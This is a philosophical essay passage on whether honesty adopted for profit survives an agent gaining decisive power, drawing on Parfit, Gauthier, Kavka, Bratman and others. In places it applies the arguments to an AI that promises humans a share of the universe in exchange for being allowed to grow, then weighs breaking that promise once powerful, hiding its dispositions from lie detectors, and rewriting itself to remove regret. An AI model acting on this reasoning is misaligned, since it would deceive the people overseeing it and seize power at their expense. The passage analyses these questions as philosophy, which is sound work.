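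On this view, the merchant's customers lose something when she becomes a person who tells the truth only when it suits her, even if telling them the truth always suits her and they never find out that she has changed. Pettit argues that if you learn years later that someone acted towards you out of friendship, you discover a good that you already had. If that is right, Power is false for any agent that cares about such goods, because decisive power does not remove them. It may even increase them, since more people depend on what a powerful agent tells them.

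A critic could object that Pettit's own explanation of why these goods matter counts against his view. He says that people care about robust help because they can rely on it, and about robust hostility because they have to be wary of it. A customer who never discovers the merchant's change of character feels just as secure as before, and if the merchant never lies to him, he comes to no harm. But the critic then has to explain why people who learn that an old friend was pretending usually feel that they had lacked something all along. That reaction is some evidence for Pettit, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only experiences matter.

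Even if Pettit is right, the good of honesty is one good among others. The powerful agent in the earlier example, with J at 30, would stay honest only if it valued what its honesty gives to others at 24 or more. Pettit also leaves every disposition open to review. He thinks people should hand control over to a disposition such as friendship but stay ready to take it back if a "red flag" goes up, as when a friend asks for help moving a body. A benevolent ruler who accepted his view would have one more reason to stay honest, though she might still lie to prevent a massacre. Pettit means these goods to count for every agent, whoever receives them, but a selfish merchant doesn't care what her customers receive, so she would have no more reason to stay honest than before.

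## Parfit and Gauthier on dispositions that have stopped paying

Does the fact that honesty made the selfish merchant rich give her any reason to stay honest now that she would do better by lying? The philosophers Derek Parfit and David Gauthier argued for years about a more general form of this question. Gauthier held that when a disposition is good for someone, it is rational to act on it, even if the act is bad for them. Parfit held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. They argued mostly through imaginary cases in which someone gains by having a disposition and is later harmed by it.

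### The traveller, the robber and the bomb

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver around and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He is a *transparent agent*, meaning others can read his real intentions, because he blushes or his voice gives him away whenever he lies. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying. He therefore knows that he won't pay, the driver can see this in his face, and she leaves him in the desert.

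Parfit gives no figures, but suppose the ride is worth 1,000 to the traveller and the reward is 100. A man who keeps his word even at a loss ends up with 900, and a man who never acts against his own interest ends up with nothing. The second man can't get the ride by deciding to pay, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. A perfect liar would get the full 1,000, so the case works only if the traveller can't deceive the driver. Being trustworthy gets the traveller the ride, costs him 100 when he reaches home, and is of no further use to him unless he needs someone else's trust. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper on rational choice, gives a version in which the traveller is dying, rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her, and the payment is $1,000.

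Another case draws on Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him call the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber says that unless he gets the gold in the safe within five minutes, he will start shooting the man's children one by one. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he means it. The man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. He drinks it and tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats and torture no longer work on him, and he is unlikely to write down a number plate in this state, so the robber has little reason to stay or to kill anyone.

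The madness probably saves the family. It also carries a small risk that the man will hurt himself or his children before the police come, and it stops being useful once the robber has gone. Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*, because the man acts irrationally while in a state that it was rational for him to bring about. Parfit means the case to refute the tempting principle that if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it cannot be irrational. While the robber is in the house, it would be irrational for the man to take an antidote, but what he does under the drug is still irrational.

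Parfit also gives an example of rational irrationality that doesn't involve drugs. Kate is a writer who wants above all to make her books as good as possible. She sometimes works until she collapses, which she thinks is bad for her, but if she cared less about the books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall. Her devotion benefits her year after year, whereas the traveller's trustworthiness benefits him in the desert and only costs him money once he is home.

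In the third case, two transparent people share a desert island. The man has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he has made himself a *threat-fulfiller*, someone who carries out his threats even when that is bad for him. He uses the bomb to make the woman his slave. Killing him wouldn't help her, because the bomb will go off unless he regularly dials a secret number. So she makes herself a *threat-ignorer*, who ignores threats whatever the consequences. He can see that she has changed and that threatening her would now only get them both killed, so he stops and she is free. Then one day he forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless she gives him a coconut she has just picked. She ignores him, and they both die. Her disposition had freed her from slavery, but it became disastrous for her once he made that threat.

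### From version A to version C

Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep agreements even when they have become a burden. On the usual self-interest theory, an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. Gauthier instead called a disposition rational if having it can be expected to be best for the agent, and an act rational if it comes from such a disposition. He argued that most people can't hide their dispositions well enough to benefit from pretending to be trustworthy, so it is better for them to be trustworthy. On this view, the traveller who pays at his front door acts rationally, though he gains nothing by paying.

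But a disposition can be good for someone at one time and bad at another, so Gauthier had to say which time matters. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, considers three versions of the view. Each gives a different condition under which it is rational to act on a disposition:

- *Version A*: When the agent acquired it, she reasonably believed that doing so would make her life go better.
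- *Version B*: She has reason to believe that acquiring it did make her life go better.
- *Version C*: She has reason to believe that having it is making her life go better now.

Version A implies that the woman on the island is rational to refuse the coconut and die, because becoming a threat-ignorer was a sensible gamble at the time. Gauthier once accepted this, writing "We are unmoved" in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He later adopted version B, which avoids the conclusion. Once the man has made his fatal threat, the woman can see that becoming a threat-ignorer has made her life go worse, so she no longer has to act as one.

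Parfit then changed the story so that, if the woman had not become a threat-ignorer, she would have obeyed some order years ago that would have killed her. Becoming a threat-ignorer has then made her life go better, even if it ends today, so version B implies that she should refuse to hand over the coconut after all. To answer the objection that death is no great loss if the alternative is slavery, Parfit added that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so she will soon be free if she hands it over. Suppose her disposition has already given her ten more years of life, and handing over the coconut would give her another thirty. Version B implies that she should give up the thirty years because of the ten she has already had.

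Parfit thinks Gauthier has to agree that she should now try to lose the disposition. If it would be irrational to keep the disposition, it is hard to see why it would be rational to die for it. The natural fallback is version C, which doesn't imply that dying for it is rational, because having the disposition is now about to kill her.

Threats are a better test of Gauthier's view than promises. Parfit admits that the view has some appeal when applied to promises, where people may feel they should keep a commitment that has served them well. *Functional Decision Theory* suggests that the moral overtones of the traveller's case may influence people's intuitions about it. Hardly anyone feels a moral duty to ignore threats, so the island case makes it easier to judge whether a disposition's past benefits are a reason to act on it.

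Gauthier thought that a subtler disposition, to ignore all threats except disastrous ones, might have been less useful to the woman to begin with. Parfit adds that if Gauthier allowed exceptions for threats, he would have to allow them for promises too, which would undermine his case for keeping promises.

Moving to version C has the same effect. The table shows whether each version makes it rational to act on the disposition.

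| | Refusing the coconut in the original story | Refusing it after the disposition has saved her life | Paying the driver on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Version C | No | No | No, unless he needs someone's trust at that moment |

Version C supports keeping a promise only if being trustworthy benefits the agent when the time comes to keep it. Parfit argues that Gauthier shows at most that being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating. The two times sometimes coincide, because someone may be negotiating a new agreement while carrying out an old one. But some promises can be broken quickly and in secret, and it would then be best for the agent to become self-interested just long enough to break them.

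Gauthier might reply that a truly trustworthy person couldn't break her promise, so it makes no sense to say that she should. Parfit answers that if only her own desires and dispositions are stopping her, she could have acted otherwise in the sense that matters. If the woman on the island can't bring herself to hand over the coconut, that may excuse her, but it doesn't make it rational for her to refuse and die. An agent that could not remove its honesty would likewise stay honest, but that would be a failure of Ability, not evidence that it had reason to stay honest.

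Parfit rejects version C as well. Gauthier had said that the man's crazy acts were rational because they helped to convince the robber that threats were useless. So Parfit supposes that the robber sees the man drink the drug and knows what it does. If the man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, the act achieves nothing. But it comes from a state that is good for him to be in, so it is rational under version C, which Parfit finds very hard to believe. He regards such acts as unwelcome side effects of a useful disposition. On his view, the traveller's payment is another such side effect, since the traveller got his ride because he was disposed to pay and gains nothing further by paying.

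### A tendency to lose bad dispositions

Suppose that honesty has brought the merchant 2,000 over twenty years, and that now she owns the city, staying honest will cost her 500 over the rest of her life, after allowing for any mistakes she would make about when to lie. By version A, it is rational for her to go on telling the truth because she had good reason to become honest. By version B, it is rational because 2,000 is more than 500. Version B oddly implies that the richer honesty has made her, the more she should be willing to lose by it. Version C leaves out the 2,000 and so gives her no reason to go on. The test that compares T, J and the cost of changing with G gives the same result, since all four are totals over the agent's future. Both would favour honesty if her judgement about when to lie were bad enough.

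Versions A and B imply only that it is rational to *act on* a disposition one has, not that it is rational to keep it. The merchant could therefore accept version B, tell no lies while she is honest, and remove her honesty this afternoon.

Parfit argues in a note that even Gauthier's own theory would support dropping a disposition once it becomes disastrous. Suppose someone tends to lose her dispositions whenever they become disastrous. That tendency would be good for her, and Gauthier says it is rational to act on dispositions that are good to have, so it is rational for her to act on this one. The argument does not rely on the ordinary self-interest theory, which Gauthier rejects. If it works, someone who shares Gauthier's respect for dispositions can still accept the premise Revision.

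It works less well for the merchant than for the woman on the island, because keeping their dispositions would kill the woman but only make the merchant a little less rich. A tendency to drop any disposition as soon as keeping it meant a loss would have ended the merchant's honesty at the first tempting sale, and it would have left the traveller in the desert. A beneficial tendency therefore has to allow some losses, and it is not obvious that decisive power would make the merchant's losses large enough to trigger the tendency. Decisive power very probably would make the losses large enough for an AI that had promised away a large part of the universe.

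It also matters whether other people can see the tendency. If the man on the island could see it, he would know that an extreme enough threat would make the woman give in, and she would be his slave again. *Are Sophisticated Consequentialists Irrational?* (2009) notes that Railton's sophisticated consequentialist is vulnerable to extreme threats for the same reason. The woman would be safer with a tendency that responded only to outside events, such as the rescue party landing. She could then ignore threats for as long as she needed to, and give up a coconut the day she was about to leave.

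Gaining decisive power is more like the rescue party than the threat, because nobody brings it about to exploit the merchant's willingness to change. But people who deal with her before she gains it may still care a great deal about what she will do afterwards.

### Whether transparent agents would have trusted her

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, discusses Hume's story of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better by helping each other harvest, but the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. Gauthier imagines an objector, perhaps Parfit, who advises this farmer to convince himself that returning the help would be rational, so that he can sincerely say he will do it. The objector would like the farmer to change his mind back after his own harvest, but concedes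 that this could happen only by luck, because nobody can arrange to hold one view now and another later. If the farmer could arrange this, his neighbour could presumably realise it, and even a sincere assurance would be worthless.

This is a serious problem for the tendency Parfit recommends. Suppose the traveller sincerely intends to pay, but has a tendency to stop being trustworthy when he gets home. If the driver sees only his present intention, he gets 1,000. If she also sees the tendency, he gets nothing. Without the tendency he would be sure of 900, so the tendency is worth having only if the chance that she will notice it is less than 10%.

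A tendency to become dishonest on gaining decisive power would do less damage to trust, as long as the power seemed unlikely. Suppose the driver will make the trip for an expected payment of at least 50. She knows that the traveller will pay her 100 unless he gains decisive power on the way. If she thinks the chance of that is 1%, her expected payment is 99, and she takes him. She refuses only if she thinks the chance is more than half. Similarly, someone buying a jar from the merchant needs her to be honest today, and wouldn't much mind knowing that she would start to lie if she ever owned the city. She could have traded with customers who knew this for most of the twenty years. But she could not have persuaded transparent-minded neighbours to rely on promises that she would have to keep after taking over, or to help her take over on the understanding that she would stay honest.

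So if the merchant had needed people's help to gain power, and they could foresee how she would change, she would have had to acquire an honesty that would survive her rise to power. But her customers could see only that she was sincere. As with the lie detector, they could not have learned from this how she would later revise her intentions.

Even if the agent needed lasting honesty to gain power, she no longer needs it once she has the power. Parfit discusses someone who carries out a threat after it has failed to deter. He grants that her prospects may once have depended on her willingness to do so, then asks, "But why should she remain faithful now?" Gauthier answers that we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it does for the agent's aims, including the opportunities it opens up. A farmer who would return help gets it, while one who considers only what is best from now on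 does not. Gauthier thinks it would be perverse to call the second way of deliberating rational when the first serves the farmer's aims better.

Gauthier proposes that it is rational to keep an assurance if keeping it leaves the agent better off than if she had never given it. The traveller passes this test, since 900 is better than nothing. So does the young AI that promises humans a share of the universe in return for being allowed to grow, because the rest would be worth far more to it than being shut down. Carrying out a failed threat does not normally pass, because the agent would have been better off not making the threat. The test doesn't assume that the agent is selfish. Gauthier says that her aim could be for the world, seen from her perspective, to go as well as possible.

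The test can prevent a worthwhile agreement when the outcome depends on luck. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer will get 5 and her neighbour 9 if they don't help each other. If they do, he gets 10, while she has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting nothing. Her expected result is 6.4, so the deal is worth making. But if she is unlucky, keeping her word will leave her worse off than if she had never given it, and the test then permits her to break it. The neighbour would get nothing in that case, so his expected result from helping is 8, less than the 9 he can get alone, and he won't help. He would help a farmer who kept her word even after bad luck. Gauthier reduces the difficulty by applying the test to whole policies. Keeping a particular commitment can then be rational even if it leaves the agent worse off than if she had never made it, provided the policy has been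 worth having.

By that standard, the merchant's twenty prosperous years would count in favour of staying honest. But this brings Gauthier back very close to version B, and to the woman on the beach. Her policy of ignoring threats saved her life, so she is better off than if she had never adopted it. The test seems to imply that she should let the man kill her while her rescuers look on. Gauthier could reply that she never expected a rescue party, since he allows that people can reasonably change their minds when their situation turns out to be significantly different from what they had reason to expect.

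If the woman can use that reply, the merchant may be able to use it too. The merchant became honest to keep her customers, and probably never imagined owning the courts and the newspapers. The AI doesn't have that excuse, because its promise was about what it would do once it became powerful. Gauthier's theory therefore gives more support to a promise made in anticipation of power than to a general honesty acquired for trade. Parfit would say that neither gives the agent a reason to be honest once honesty is no longer beneficial.

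## Theories that tell their followers to forget them

If the merchant had forgotten that she became honest for profit, she might never ask whether honesty still paid. The premise Awareness might then be false of her. Parfit and Railton discuss people who have reason to forget even the theory by which they chose how to live.

### Theories that succeed by losing their believers

Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if, by its own standard, its followers ought to stop believing it and believe something else. He argues that such a theory does not thereby refute itself. Suppose that people who believe the self-interest theory become untrustworthy and lose money as a result. The theory implies that they should change their beliefs if they can, since that would be best for them. If they change and prosper, they have succeeded by the theory's standard, and if they could change but don't, their losses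 are no objection to it. A doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate is likewise not to blame if the patient stays and dies. There would be an objection to the theory only if people did badly by its standard *because* they did what it recommended.

Railton imagines an extreme case in which an all-knowing demon controls the world's fate and punishes humanity terribly to the extent that people do not follow a Kantian morality. (Immanuel Kant held that lying is wrong whatever its consequences.) Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to "erase consequentialism from the human memory" and prevent anyone from reviving it. Railton doesn't think this would refute consequentialism, because whether a theory is true and whether people should accept it are different questions. Parfit makes the same point with a Satan who ensures that believing the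 best moral theory, whatever it is, has bad effects by that theory's own standard. For example, if the best theory forbids deception, Satan makes those who believe it more deceitful.

Like the merchant's customers, the demon makes honesty beneficial. If it died a century after people burned the last consequentialist book, some lies would begin to do more good than harm. But nobody would know that honesty had ever depended on a demon, so people would presumably go on telling the truth.

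### Why the hypnotist has to remove the memory

Parfit imagines that lie detectors have become so cheap and accurate that nobody can deceive anyone, so people benefit from being trustworthy. He also assumes that they could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for them. They would have a strong reason to acquire this belief, but it is hard to believe something merely because believing it would be useful. So they might hire hypnotists, who would also have to make them forget the treatment. Parfit compares them to someone who learns that he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. If he remembered doing this, he would know that the belief was false. To abandon consequentialism in this way, a whole society might have to undergo hypnosis, bring up its children differently and hide the process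 from future historians.

The comparison with illness is inexact because the sick man remembers a diagnosis, which is evidence that he is ill. If the merchant remembered her hypnotist, she would know only that she used to value honesty for its profits and had paid to think otherwise. She might decide that her old view was the mistake. She would still have some reason to worry, because the hypnotist would have given her the new belief whether or not it was true. As Parfit argues, the usefulness of a belief is no evidence for it. If the self-interest theory is true, the belief that it is rational to keep costly promises is false, and if the theory is false, its recommendations can't support the belief. These arguments leave her belief unsupported, which is less damaging than a diagnosis.

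Many agents could also become honest without changing their beliefs. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist knows why he cultivates his dispositions but doesn't think about it all the time. Kate, the novelist, still believes that her overwork is irrational. An agent needs the hypnotist only if it can't be honest while believing that honesty is just a means. Parfit doubted that consequentialism is wholly self-effacing in the real world.

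### Forgetting the reason or forgetting the standard

Suppose the hypnotist removes the merchant's memories of losing trade and deciding to reform, but leaves her as interested in profit as ever. On the day she buys the last newspaper, she can still ask whether honesty benefits her now. She doesn't need to know why she took up the habit, because T, J, C and G are all totals over the future. Someone who inherits a factory can decide to close it without knowing why his grandfather built it. With the memories gone, nothing would remind her that her honesty had depended on her circumstances, so she might take longer to review it, but she would reach the same decision.

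To be safe from the review, she would also have to forget the standard, so that she no longer judged honesty by its results. She might then notice that lying had become safe and profitable, but she wouldn't see why that mattered. Awareness would be true of her, but Ground would be false, because her reason for honesty would no longer depend on outcomes. So complete self-effacement would leave her honest but no longer a consequentialist, though she had good consequentialist reasons for the change.

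Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, claimed that a theory nobody believed would no longer be effective. Parfit replied that it would still have effects, because people's earlier belief in the theory would have led to their new beliefs and the good results of those beliefs. In the same way, the merchant's concern for profit could be the reason she is honest long after she has stopped caring about profit.

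### Keeping someone who remembers

Parfit thinks complete self-effacement would be dangerous, because circumstances change. Suppose everyone gives up consequentialism for an improved version of ordinary morality, and later changes in the world make this morality more likely to lead to a nuclear war. Nobody would revise it for that reason, because nobody would remember that they had adopted it for its results. He therefore suggests that a few people should go on believing consequentialism and keep convincing evidence of what everyone else has forgotten. They would reveal the evidence only if the new morality became disastrous, so that other people would lose confidence in their beliefs and the disaster could be avoided.

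The theory would then be only partly self-effacing. Something similar could happen within one mind if the merchant sincerely believed in honesty from day to day while part of her monitored the results. She would then be much like an agent who meets Railton's counterfactual condition. Either arrangement makes Awareness true again, because the believers are kept in reserve to notice when circumstances change. How much they threaten honesty depends on when they are supposed to act. Parfit's believers step in only to prevent a disaster, so they would let the merchant go on losing modest sums.

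Under Sidgwick's "esoteric morality", those who hold the theory remember it but hide it from everyone else. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) argued that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that people should keep this opinion itself comparatively secret. Such secrecy protects other people's honesty but not the agent's own. For example, a merchant who followed Sidgwick might have the city's schools teach children never to lie while he himself lied to the children's parents.

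| | Who remembers why honesty was useful? | Who notices when it stops being useful? | Who is still honest afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete self-effacement | Nobody | Nobody who would think it mattered | Everyone |
| Partial self-effacement | A few people, or part of one mind | Those few, or that part | Everyone, unless the few step in |
| Secret morality | Those who hold the theory | Those who hold the theory | Those who don't know about it |

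Sidgwick thought that such exceptions would be rare, and lying was one of his examples. If we all agreed that anyone may lie, the feeling against lying would fade, whereas we can all agree that anyone may stay celibate because most people will want to marry anyway. So in a community of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could excuse a lie by saying that most other people would go on telling the truth. In an actual society one more liar might do no harm, but Sidgwick thought that a conscientious person could very rarely be sure of this. He also warned that concealment usually damages the agent's own "habits of veracity". Decisive power removes much of the uncertainty, since other people can't imitate a lie they never detect. The damage to the agent's habits remains, but it matters only if the agent still has some use for them.

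Critics object to the secrecy itself. Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, distinguishes esoteric theories, which some people ought not to believe, from indirect theories, which everyone may believe but need not use for every decision. He argues that a moral theory imposes burdens on people and can't justify them unless those people can examine the theory. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick. Railton says that requiring a moral theory to be public begs the question, because it exempts spreading a theory from assessment by its consequences. If Cholbi is right, a consequentialist who needs to keep her theory secret has a reason to doubt it, but this would stop her from lying only if she found his argument convincing.

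### A letter to be opened on gaining power

Complete forgetting does the most damage when honesty becomes harmful. A benevolent ruler who became honest to help her people might one day face a question whose true answer would start a massacre. If she had forgotten her reason for being honest, she couldn't consider whether that reason still applied. The hypnotist could have given her a belief with exceptions, but only for situations that someone had foreseen.

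An agent that expects to gain power therefore has reason to leave itself a reminder. Before seeing the hypnotist, the merchant could give her lawyer a letter explaining everything, with instructions to return it to her if she ever owned the courts. She would then forget the letter too, so she would pass a lie detector as any sincere agent would. As long as nobody found the letter, people would trust her as much as someone who really was going to stay honest.

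Whether the letter is worth the risk depends on how likely she is to gain power. In the earlier invented figures, trust was worth 100 to the weak agent, and the powerful agent stood to gain 24 by dropping its honesty if J was 30. If the merchant has a 1% chance of gaining decisive power, the letter is worth 0.24 to her on average, so she shouldn't write it if the chance that her customers will find it and stop trusting her is above 0.24%. If she has a 50% chance of gaining power, the letter is worth 12, and she can accept a risk of up to 12%. So the agents with the most reason to arrange a reminder are those most likely to become powerful, and their later honesty matters most to everyone else.

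The letter might not work. If the merchant really believes that lying is wrong, she may decide that a worse woman wrote it, and burn it. Parfit expects people to lose a moral belief when they learn that it came from self-deception. If he is right, the letter would end her honesty, but so might finding an old receipt from the hypnotist. If he is wrong, her honesty could survive either discovery, and she didn't need to forget. So forgetting helps only if learning where her honesty came from would end it, and only until she finds out.

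### An agent that studies its own origins

A curious agent that had made itself forget its theory would probably find out eventually. Hypnosis leaves evidence such as receipts, witnesses and gaps in a diary, and a powerful agent could search every archive. An agent that could inspect its own code might find the change itself. It could also rediscover the standard without learning anything about its past, because the idea of judging acts by their results is simple enough to think of again. This is why Railton's consequentialists would have to prevent a revival of their theory as well as erase it. Cholbi points out that those who hold an esoteric theory must hide the evidence for it from everyone else, or make that evidence look weak. An agent that had completely effaced its own theory would have nobody to do this for it. If some part of the agent remembered enough to do it, the effacement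 would be only partial.

Honesty might itself lead the agent to investigate. Queloz (2018) explains in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* that Williams thought truthfulness includes persistence in finding things out and resistance to self-deception, as well as sincerity towards others. Someone truthful in this sense would want to know why several weeks were missing from her diary, while someone who merely refrained from deceiving other people might not look into it.

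Williams also gave a reason to think that truthfulness can survive such an investigation. People in different places need to pool what they know, and the pool will fail if they tell the truth only when it suits them, so they need to value truthfulness for its own sake. Queloz calls this "self-effacing functionality", meaning that a practice is useful only because people do not engage in it for its usefulness. Someone who learns this can consistently think that truthfulness is both valuable in itself and useful, but not that it is valuable in itself and *only* useful. Williams criticised utilitarians for trying to combine these last two thoughts by valuing truthfulness for itself in daily life and treating it as a mere means in a "cool hour" of reflection.

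The effect of the discovery depends on what the merchant values when she makes it. If she now cares about honesty for its own sake, and can connect it with other things she cares about, such as self-respect, she need not be troubled that it began as a way to keep customers. If the discovery also brings back her old belief that only profit matters, she will again see honesty only as a means, and she now has little use for it. Williams's defence of truthfulness appeals to a need to pool information, which an agent with decisive power might no longer have. But Queloz notes that Williams offered this need as part of a sufficient condition for something to be good in itself, not a necessary one. An agent that had outgrown the need would lose one argument for valuing honesty, but could still value it.

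## Resolute choice and the toxin puzzle

Some philosophers think that if adopting a plan was rational, carrying it out can be rational too, even when a fresh choice would favour dropping it. On this view, an agent that cares only about results and remembers why it became honest can rationally stay honest because that was its plan. Unlike the man who takes Parfit's drug, such an agent doesn't make itself irrational.

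### Three ways of following a plan

The traveller in the desert makes two choices. First he forms an intention to pay or not, and the driver reads it and either takes him home or leaves him there. If she takes him, he then chooses at his front door whether to pay. On the earlier figures, he ends up with 900 if he rides and pays, 1,000 if he rides and doesn't pay, and 0 if she leaves him.

A *naive chooser* adopts the plan that looks best at the moment, without asking whether he will follow it later. He can see that the driver won't take someone who intends to cheat her, so he sincerely plans to pay. When he gets home, he chooses again and keeps the money. He gets 1,000 if the driver reads only his present intention, but 0 if she can predict him better than he predicts himself.

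A *sophisticated chooser* predicts his later choices and plans around them. (This term is unrelated to Railton's sophisticated consequentialist.) He first considers the choice he would face at the front door, sees that he would keep the money, and rules out every plan that involves paying. The driver can see this too, so the chooser gets 0.

A *resolute chooser* compares whole plans, adopts the best one he can sincerely adopt, and carries it out because he adopted it. He can't plan to ride and keep the money, because the driver would notice. So he plans to pay, pays, and ends up with 900.

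The philosopher Edward McClennen, who defended resolute choice, shares Gauthier's view that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well it serves the agent overall, not act by act (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dynamic Choice*, 2007). The traveller could also get home by arranging a penalty for not paying, but this takes time and money, and a resolute traveller doesn't need it.

The argument for discarding honesty best fits a naive chooser, who becomes honest in good faith and chooses again once she has power. A sophisticated chooser who foresaw her power would never have intended to stay honest after gaining it. Only a resolute chooser would both form that intention and act on it.

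### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a similar case, but with no driver who deserves her money. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, because whether you are paid will be settled by ten in the morning.

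If you plan to intend tonight to drink the toxin and then change your mind in the morning, you don't really intend to drink it; at most you intend to intend to. The billionaire's terms also rule out giving yourself an extra reason to drink it, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't, or signing a contract that would give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't. Hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts are ruled out too. As midnight approaches, you can tell yourself that you will drink the toxin, but saying so doesn't make you intend to.

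Kavka thinks an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act. If it were a command that people gave themselves, you could simply give the command at midnight. The million dollars gives you a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to *drink* it and a good reason not to. People can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like, because reasons for acting constrain intentions as evidence constrains beliefs. Rudy-Hiller (2019) observes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers of action usually agree that the puzzle reveals some limit on forming intentions, but disagree about what the limit is.

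If Kavka is right, an agent that expects to have no reason to be honest once it is powerful can't sincerely intend to be honest then, however much it would gain from the intention. The merchant could be sincere for twenty years because she never thought about owning the city. An AI bargaining over its own rise to power can hardly avoid thinking about what it will do afterwards, so it could be sincere only if it was mistaken about its future reasons or had some further reason to keep its word.

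### Why Gauthier would drink the toxin

Gauthier agrees that a rational person can't intend to do what she expects to have no good reason to do, but he thinks you do have a good reason to drink the toxin. If you drink it, you end up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither. Drinking therefore passes the test he applies to promises, that of whether keeping one leaves you better off than if you had never made it.

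To make this less strange, Gauthier imagines that just before midnight you could have someone tie you to a couch and put a tube in your mouth, with a timed lock that would release the toxin in the morning. If this would convince the billionaire, it would be reasonable to accept a miserable night and a day's illness for a million dollars. He argues that it must then also be rational simply to make up your mind to drink, which gets you the same money without the night on the couch.

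An objector can agree that making up your mind would be the better method, if you could do it, and still say that drinking is irrational. On the couch you never have to choose to drink, because the toxin flows regardless of what you want by then. Gauthier replies that on the objector's view a rational person has to get around her own rationality to get the money, and that a theory of rationality should not put her in this position if another theory can avoid it.

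The objector might also suggest that your reasons change in strength. At midnight the advantages of the whole plan weigh most with you, so you can sincerely intend to drink. In the afternoon the illness weighs most, so you don't drink. Gauthier answers that this works only if you don't foresee the change. If you know at midnight that the illness will weigh most in the afternoon, you know that you won't drink.

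Gauthier has not persuaded most of his critics. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that the rationality of intending to drink transfers to drinking. He also rejects a separate argument for drinking, that intending to drink amounts to promising yourself you will. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier and McClennen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no wide agreement that drinking is rational, and many people who find drinking absurd count that against any theory that recommends it. The intuition that the traveller should pay is weak evidence for resolute choice, since much of it seems to disappear in the toxin puzzle, where there is no driver to pay.

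### Bratman's test of regret

Michael Bratman also thinks that plans have some authority over later choices, but he would not drink the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he says that people need settled plans because they have too little time and attention to keep planning from scratch, and because they can't coordinate their activities unless they can predict what they will do.

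Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, sets out two principles that create a problem when combined. The *linking principle* is that you shouldn't form an intention if you now believe that you should rationally abandon it when the time comes. On the *standard view*, what you should do at any time depends on how you rank your options at that time. A sophisticated chooser accepts both, so she can't rationally resolve to resist a temptation if she expects to prefer giving in. A resolute chooser keeps the linking principle but ranks her options as she did when she made the plan. This seems to leave her too little to decide when she acts.

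Bratman's solution is a *no-regret condition*, under which you should stick to a plan if, at the end of it, you would be glad you had and would regret it if you hadn't. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, gives the example of someone who wants to work after dinner and so has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. Halfway through the meal, she prefers to have a second glass, just this once. She knows that she would later regret drinking it and would be glad to have refused, so refusing can be rational.

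Drinking the toxin fails both parts of the condition. If you don't drink it, by evening you will be rich and well, with nothing to regret. If you do, you will be ill and wish you hadn't. So you should abandon any plan to drink it, and by the linking principle you can't rationally form one. Bratman accepts that a rational person will not get the million dollars.

He allows a presumption in favour of keeping any earlier policy, so the burden of proof is on a challenge to it. But he thinks a clear present preference for something else normally meets that burden, and that keeping the policy regardless would be "policy worship". The dinner case is different because the prospect of regret discredits the preference for a second glass.

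Holton objects that the condition depends too much on temperament. His character Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with. He plainly ought to commit to one of them and stick to it. But if he is naturally contented, he won't regret abandoning either woman, and if he is naturally discontented, he will be sorry whatever he does. Either way he fails the condition. The objection is more serious for an agent that can rewrite itself. It could break its promise and delete the regret, and Bratman's condition would then give it no reason to have kept the promise.

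### Holton on leaving a question closed

Holton's own account depends on when a person should reconsider at all. According to Holton's *Bibliography*, his paper *Rational Resolve* (2004) starts from evidence that temptation changes people's beliefs as well as their desires, and not always irrationally. Someone who has given up smoking may sincerely come to believe that one cigarette would do no harm. If she reopened the question, she would conclude that smoking was best, and would then have to act against her own judgement to keep her resolution. But it can be rational for her not to reopen it, in which case she never changes her mind. Holton sees weakness of will as being too ready to revise one's intentions.

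This helps less with the toxin. The smoker has reason to trust the judgement she made before the craving more than the one she would make during it, but nothing distorts your judgement on the afternoon when you are supposed to drink. You knew at midnight everything you know now, including that drinking would achieve nothing, so it is hard to see what you would gain by refusing to reconsider.

### The promise after gaining power

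Suppose an AI promised people a tenth of the universe if they let it grow, and it now has the power to keep everything. If the whole universe is worth 100, the AI gets 90 by keeping its promise and 100 by breaking it, and it would have got 0 if people had shut it down. These payoffs are in the same order as the traveller's, so a resolute chooser would keep the promise. The four accounts of the toxin puzzle differ.

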